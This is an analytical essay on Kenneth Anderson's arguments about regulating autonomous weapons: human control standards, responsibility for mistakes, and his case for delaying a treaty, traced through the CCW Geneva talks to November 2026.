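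Anderson and colleagues came close to accepting this in 2014. They wrote that commanders would still have to judge the likely presence of civilians, the military advantage and the weapon's limitations before using it, and that humans would often do much of the legal analysis. They differ from Nash mainly on how much one human decision may cover.

The charge of redundancy is also weakest here. Roff and Moyes argued that telling armies to obey the law is not enough, because the law does not fix the size of an "attack". If a machine can strike scattered targets over a long period, its users may call the whole operation one attack and treat a single human decision as covering all of it. Requiring a new human judgment for each tactical attack would settle something the law leaves open, though states would still have to agree on where one attack ends and the next begins.

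Crootof accepted half of Anderson's dilemma, agreeing that any definition that put human control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians "must be rejected outright". Crootof argued that existing law should set the minimum and that more control could still help, for instance by making it easier for an operator to take precautions. Crootof also thought vagueness was useful, because states can agree on a general phrase and work out its meaning through practice, as they have with the rule against indiscriminate weapons.

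On this view, a rule can add to the law without contradicting it, a possibility the dilemma leaves out. Anderson might object that a rule makes little difference if it gives way whenever breaking it would have better effects. But it would matter when nobody knows whether a human or a machine would do better, which is still usually the case where civilians and fighters mix.

States could make meaningful human control a legal requirement even if it conflicted with an effects-based approach. They can ban a method of warfare even if it would sometimes do less harm than the alternatives. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare, even where the alternative is to shoot. Anderson's objection to such a rule is ultimately moral.

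Anderson's opponents also make moral arguments. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator on unlawful killings, distinguished whether robots can make decisions to kill from whether they should (Heyns 2017). Low error rates are relevant only to the first question, and he thought that letting robots decide who dies might violate human dignity however accurate they were. Anderson and Waxman granted that being killed by a machine's decision might diminish a person's dignity, but held that dignity must give way if the machine clearly kills fewer people. The central disagreement is therefore about how to weigh dignity against lives saved, which better machines will not resolve.

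Malinowski's strongest argument, by contrast, is about effects. Soldiers can refuse orders, and a dictator with an army of autonomous weapons would no longer have to worry about refusals. Anderson and Waxman answered that the moral code of Assad's commanders would not decide whether he used chemical weapons, and that he did not need sophisticated robots to massacre civilians. That may be true of Assad, but it does not show that refusals never save lives. A count of mistaken strikes, like the one in the table above, would not include lives saved this way, because the killings soldiers refuse to carry out are deliberate.

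Lawyers are still divided over the dilemma. Dear and Pacholska, in *The Misguided Effort to Regulate Military AI*, defend the charge that the standard is redundant, arguing that existing law is neutral between technologies, keeps humans accountable and needs no additions for narrow AI. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asks what the existing duty to verify targets requires when a machine selects them. If specialists must still work that out, it is too early to claim that the law already contains everything useful in the standard. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, observe that most of the literature is about whether autonomous weapons would break particular rules, and they look for the problem in the limits of law itself. Anderson's dilemma doesn't address that kind of objection, because it measures the standard only against existing legal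 principles.

### Who answers for a mistake

Supporters of human control also argue that without it nobody could fairly be held responsible when a machine kills the wrong people. Anderson replied in 2016 that responsibility in armed forces is already divided. Pilots, and sailors who fire missiles at points hundreds of miles away, rely on the fallible work of specialists they will never meet. He argued that autonomous weapons add nothing truly new to this. He admitted it was "open to debate" whether a crew's reliance on a machine's designers and programmers would satisfy the laws of war in a given case.

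The 2017 chapter with Waxman adds that criminal trials are only one way to enforce the law. Anderson and Waxman put more weight on the responsibility of the state or armed group as a whole, and on sanctions and pressure to deter violations. They thought it would be wrong to give up a weapon that reduced harm just so that there would always be a person to blame.

Anderson is right that divided responsibility is familiar, but in an ordinary military accident investigators can often find someone who was careless or disobeyed an order. Crootof describes a harder case, in which a trained and informed operator launches a well-tested weapon and it still causes a serious violation that nobody intended. International criminal law generally requires wilful action, so no one is guilty.

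But Crootof's case also weakens the other side's argument, because the operator had meaningful control by most definitions. Human control would therefore not close the gap, and Crootof proposed that states pay compensation for "war torts", a remedy closer to Anderson and Waxman's emphasis on the state than to criminal trials. Roff and Moyes claim more modestly that a control requirement would at least establish in advance who is answerable.

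### "Judgment" and "control"

The United States has resisted the word "control" in Geneva, arguing that a focus on it "would obscure rather than clarify" the real challenges, according to a US statement quoted in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* Roff came to think that the two sides disagreed about very little, and argued in a December 2016 paper, and again in 2024 for CERL, that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" essentially mean the same thing. Control in this sense consists of rules and processes, such as those governing who may authorise an attack and what they may delegate. It has never meant physical control of a weapon after its release, since even an archer cannot control an arrow in flight.

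If Roff is right, the dilemma Anderson posed for "meaningful human control" also applies to the directive's phrase. Either "appropriate levels of human judgment" adds nothing to the law of armed conflict, or it requires a human role regardless of effects. Anderson's best reply is that the directive is one department's policy, which it can adjust for each weapon, whereas a treaty standard would bind many states that read it differently. Anderson and Waxman predicted such a disagreement in 2017. The United States would claim that its weapons already had meaningful human control, campaigners would insist that no truly autonomous weapon could have it, and some of its rivals would praise the standard while secretly building such weapons.

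The two phrases lead to different results in at least one case. Under the directive, senior officials could approve the imagined warship's boat-hunting missiles even if a human made only a single decision, at launch. Roff and Moyes would require a new human order before each further attack.

By 2026 the chair of the Geneva talks was using both words. An April report, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), calls for both to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. That wording makes human involvement a means of obeying the law, so Anderson's charge of inconsistency largely doesn't apply. The charge of redundancy remains open until states agree on what a commander must decide for each attack.

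## A treaty from the Geneva talks: Anderson's case for waiting

Anderson also objected to the Geneva talks because he thought states were trying to write rules too early.

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, which the parties to the CCW held in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. France chaired the first and Germany the other two. The first had a mandate only "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Roughly 90 states attended each meeting, along with UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups, and specialists in robotics, law and ethics gave presentations. Waxman spoke at the first meeting.

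The US delegation said in 2014 that it was premature to decide where the talks should lead. It offered the directive as an example of a national policy and at later meetings suggested a non-binding document on how to carry out weapons reviews. This was close to what Anderson and Waxman had been recommending since 2013.

### From a moratorium to three tiers

In the spring of 2013 Christof Heyns, then a UN investigator, recommended that states declare national moratoria on autonomous weapons until they had agreed on a legal framework. He also wanted a high-level UN panel to work out a policy. Anderson and Waxman replied in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They thought Heyns had been fairer to the other side than most advocates of a ban, but they rejected the moratorium and any leading role for the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights.

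They argued that a moratorium would raise the same line-drawing problem as a ban. They predicted that the states with the least invested in such weapons would sign up, while the states that caused the most worry would defect. They also expected rules to carry more weight if those rules came out of discussions among the states building the technology. The CCW partly met this condition, because the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all parties to it.

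After the first Geneva meeting, Anderson and colleagues accepted that "some form of international instrument" would probably be needed eventually. Their 2014 paper proposed work on three tiers:

- **International.** At a minimum, states would confirm that existing law governs autonomous weapons, that such weapons are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. The instrument could go further and list what commanders must know before using one. It could also set design rules, such as a human override, a mechanism by which the weapon disables itself, or a minimum standard for sensors.
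- **National.** Each state, and above all each state developing such weapons, would adopt its own rules and publish its general policy, as the Pentagon had done. Many details would stay secret.
- **Industry and armed forces.** Developers would get clear guidance on what not to build. Armed forces would write operating procedures, and lawyers would help engineers turn legal requirements into tests with measurable results.

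The international tier could take the form of a new CCW protocol. The three authors leaned towards something like the *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law on cyber warfare that a NATO centre commissioned from experts, but they wanted states to be more directly involved.

Two years later, Anderson ended his solo paper *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems* by calling even informal international discussions within a treaty process "by many years premature".

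Both papers argue that a treaty should come only after states have built weapons, reviewed them, exchanged information and converged on common standards. The 2014 paper also warned that formal negotiations that begin too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions".

The 2014 and 2016 papers differ on how much time there was. In 2014 the three authors saw a "unique (although probably short-lived) opportunity" to develop rules before armed forces fielded the weapons in large numbers. In 2016 Anderson still saw an opportunity to help establish stable rules, but thought that, for new treaty law, taking it meant "holding back rather than rushing in". The informal Geneva meetings fit the 2014 advice reasonably well, but Anderson rejects them in the 2016 paper.

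The papers also conflict over what a treaty should contain. Anderson argued in 2016 that any treaty text would have to be abstract, but he and his co-authors had earlier suggested two fairly concrete rules, a required override and a minimum standard for sensors. They had also wanted all three tiers to advance in parallel, so leaving such rules to national policy for now and the treaty for later would not reconcile the papers. Either Anderson had changed his mind or his co-authors had been keener on an early instrument than he was. The 2016 paper cites the earlier one without mentioning any disagreement.

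### The argument of 2016

Anderson's case for waiting runs as follows:

1. Good rules about weapons depend on details, such as what a system can do, in which surroundings, and how reliably. States learn these by developing weapons and putting them through weapons reviews.
2. The weapons in dispute did not yet exist, apart from a few defences against missiles and rockets. A treaty written in 2016 could therefore contain only general principles. That would suit advocates of a ban, because it is easy to read a strict and vague principle as a prohibition.
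3. States speak openly only when they believe a discussion is provisional. Once they suspect that it will lead to a treaty, they hedge what they say to protect their interests, and shared standards do not emerge.
4. Treaty talks would therefore almost certainly be futile, and might "permanently derail" the slower work that could succeed.

He wanted friendly states to develop common standards among themselves first and then approach others cautiously, making clear that nobody was drafting a treaty.

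The imagined boat-hunting missile shows what he meant by details. A useful rule might confine it to a certain area of sea for a certain number of hours. The right limits depend on how often its seeker mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, which nobody knows until the navy has tested the missile among real traffic. Before then, negotiators can write only that area and time must be limited, which leaves each navy to choose its own limits.

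Anderson may have understated the experience that states already had. The same paper says that the United States and Israel had for years put systems such as the Phalanx and Iron Dome through systematic legal review, and they could have shared some of what they learned. But hardly anyone disputes that those systems are lawful, so those lessons would not have settled much about weapons for use in cities.

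The argument also applies only to rules that depend on how well a weapon performs. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR in November 2026 that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is not a problem "you can fix with better technology". If she is right, test results are irrelevant to the question, and there is no reason to wait for them. Anderson's case for delay therefore depends on his view that the law should judge weapons by their effects.

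### Blinding lasers

The 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers is the obvious precedent for acting early. Anderson and colleagues dealt with it in a footnote, arguing that its narrow wording supports their position because it follows the general rule that a weapon's legality depends on its intended use.

The protocol shows that a weapon can be banned before it causes casualties. It is weaker evidence against Anderson's argument for waiting until there is actual technology to examine. By 1995 a Chinese company was marketing a laser that could damage eyesight and the US Army was developing one, so negotiators had a good idea of what they were prohibiting. They could also define the weapon by the single injury it caused, which isn't possible with autonomous weapons. Armed forces gave up little by accepting the ban, but autonomy is worth far more to them because the faster system tends to win.

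Campaigners can learn from the precedent that an early rule may work if it is narrow. The nearest equivalent would be a protocol against weapons that select people as targets, which would not cover missile defences. Even that would need careful drafting. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a ban on "lethal decision making" by machines does not settle whether a machine may attack a tank or a ship with people inside.

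### The comparison with cyber-weapons

If the aim was to prevent harm, Anderson asked, why were states in a hurry over autonomous weapons and not over cyber-weapons? The two have much in common. Both can strike from far away, both rely on civilian technology and on software that is hard to inspect, and both can make it difficult to identify the attacker. On most of the differences, he thought cyber-weapons looked worse:

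| | Cyber-weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| In use by 2016? | Yes, and spreading fast | Only in limited defensive forms |
| Needed to build one | A small team, or even one person | An advanced military industry |
| Reach | Some can copy themselves and spread out of control | A physical machine on a particular battlefield |
| Danger to civilians | High, because armed forces and civilians share networks | Lower by orders of magnitude |
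| Campaign for a ban | None | Stop Killer Robots |

Anderson offered several explanations, which he called hypotheses. Many states can make cyber-weapons, so their governments consider what they would lose under a treaty. Only a few states could build advanced autonomous weapons, and the rest would lose little by restricting them. Some might want time to catch up, others might want to restrain the United States, and others might threaten new law to extract other benefits.

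Anderson also suggested that certain Western European governments, secure under the NATO guarantee, were simply following their domestic campaigners, who were following groups like Human Rights Watch. Finally, officials can talk about principles when the weapons lie in the future, but when they deal with existing cyber-weapons, they have to ask what a treaty could say and how anyone would enforce it.

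The contrast was smaller than Anderson made it out to be. States had been discussing cyber-weapons at the UN for years, and in 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for behaviour online. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons produced eleven non-binding principles in 2019.

Anderson's hypotheses about motives are hard to test, since a government that fears being attacked with autonomous weapons will vote much like one that wants to restrain Washington. Recent evidence counts against the NATO explanation, because Belgium was the only NATO member among the countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

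Anderson's claim about industry has held up least well. He had in mind the Predator or Reaper drone, which takes a sophisticated industrial base to build and maintain. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some autonomous weapons are now easy to buy or even make, including for criminal groups. To the extent that this is true, one of Anderson's main reasons for worrying more about cyber-weapons now applies to autonomous weapons too.

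### From the informal meetings to November 2026

In December 2016 the parties to the CCW replaced the informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. The principles affirm, among other things, that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states must review new weapons.

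This is roughly what Anderson had predicted. The principles are general, and many restate existing law. They also come close to the minimum version of the instrument he and his co-authors proposed in 2014, so by his own standard they have some value.

The group's last mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a draft that states revised from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations" in a joint statement, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025)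 counted the statement among the highlights of that session. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that had said they were ready to negotiate on the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

Delegates worked through the draft again at the session of 2–6 March 2026, as Varella (2026) describes in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. In den Bosch told Le Poidevin (2026), a Reuters reporter, that progress was urgently needed, and warned that technology would overtake states if they waited. The United States and Russia still held that existing law was enough. The group adopted its final report by consensus in early September. Consensus required a "heavily watered-down" text, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

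A CCW review conference then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had warned a few days earlier that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Russia held up the start by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of binding rules at 98. But any one of the 128 parties could block a decision. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, followed the wording as it changed:

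| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
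| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States adopted the last version on 21 November. They have until 2028 to work out the instrument and have not decided whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favorably.

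Anderson expected treaty talks to be futile, and after twelve years there are still no binding rules. The 2014 warning about rigid positions also looks sound, since delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

Anderson's reason for expecting failure, that states lacked the experience to write good rules, holds up less well. The United States, Russia and Israel know much more about these weapons than they did in 2016, and they were among the states most reluctant to accept binding rules. Experience seems to have given them more to protect. If so, waiting makes a treaty better informed but also less likely, a danger the 2014 paper warned of when it called the opportunity short-lived.

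Even with a treaty possible, the United States and Australia both submitted papers in Geneva explaining how they review or control autonomous weapons, although the detailed reviews that would interest other states most have stayed secret.

His alternative has also produced few results. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, outside any treaty process, and more than 50 states later endorsed it. This is close to the procedure Anderson recommended, but the declaration also consists mostly of general principles. The abstraction he blamed on negotiating a treaty too early may therefore come from getting dozens of governments to agree.

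### How long to wait

Weapons have changed a good deal since 2016. NPR reported in November 2026 that semi-autonomous drones were killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that drones had caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan that year, according to the UN. People still controlled these drones remotely. Activists told ABC News that armed forces had already used drones that strike independently in a few places, though not widely.

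On this evidence, the decade of delay was less reckless than campaigners feared, because machines that choose their own human targets are still uncommon. But Anderson can no longer say there is nothing concrete to regulate. Some drones now home in on a target unaided, and negotiators could ask how they perform when the radio link fails or how often they hit the wrong vehicle, though armed forces may refuse to answer. Anderson never specified how much experience would be enough, so a government that wants no treaty can call every proposal premature.

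Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Like-minded states did this with the treaties on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), after the CCW had failed to ban either weapon. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they were leaving. Anderson and Waxman's objection to Heyns's moratorium would apply to a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, which would probably begin without most of the states that build the most advanced ones.
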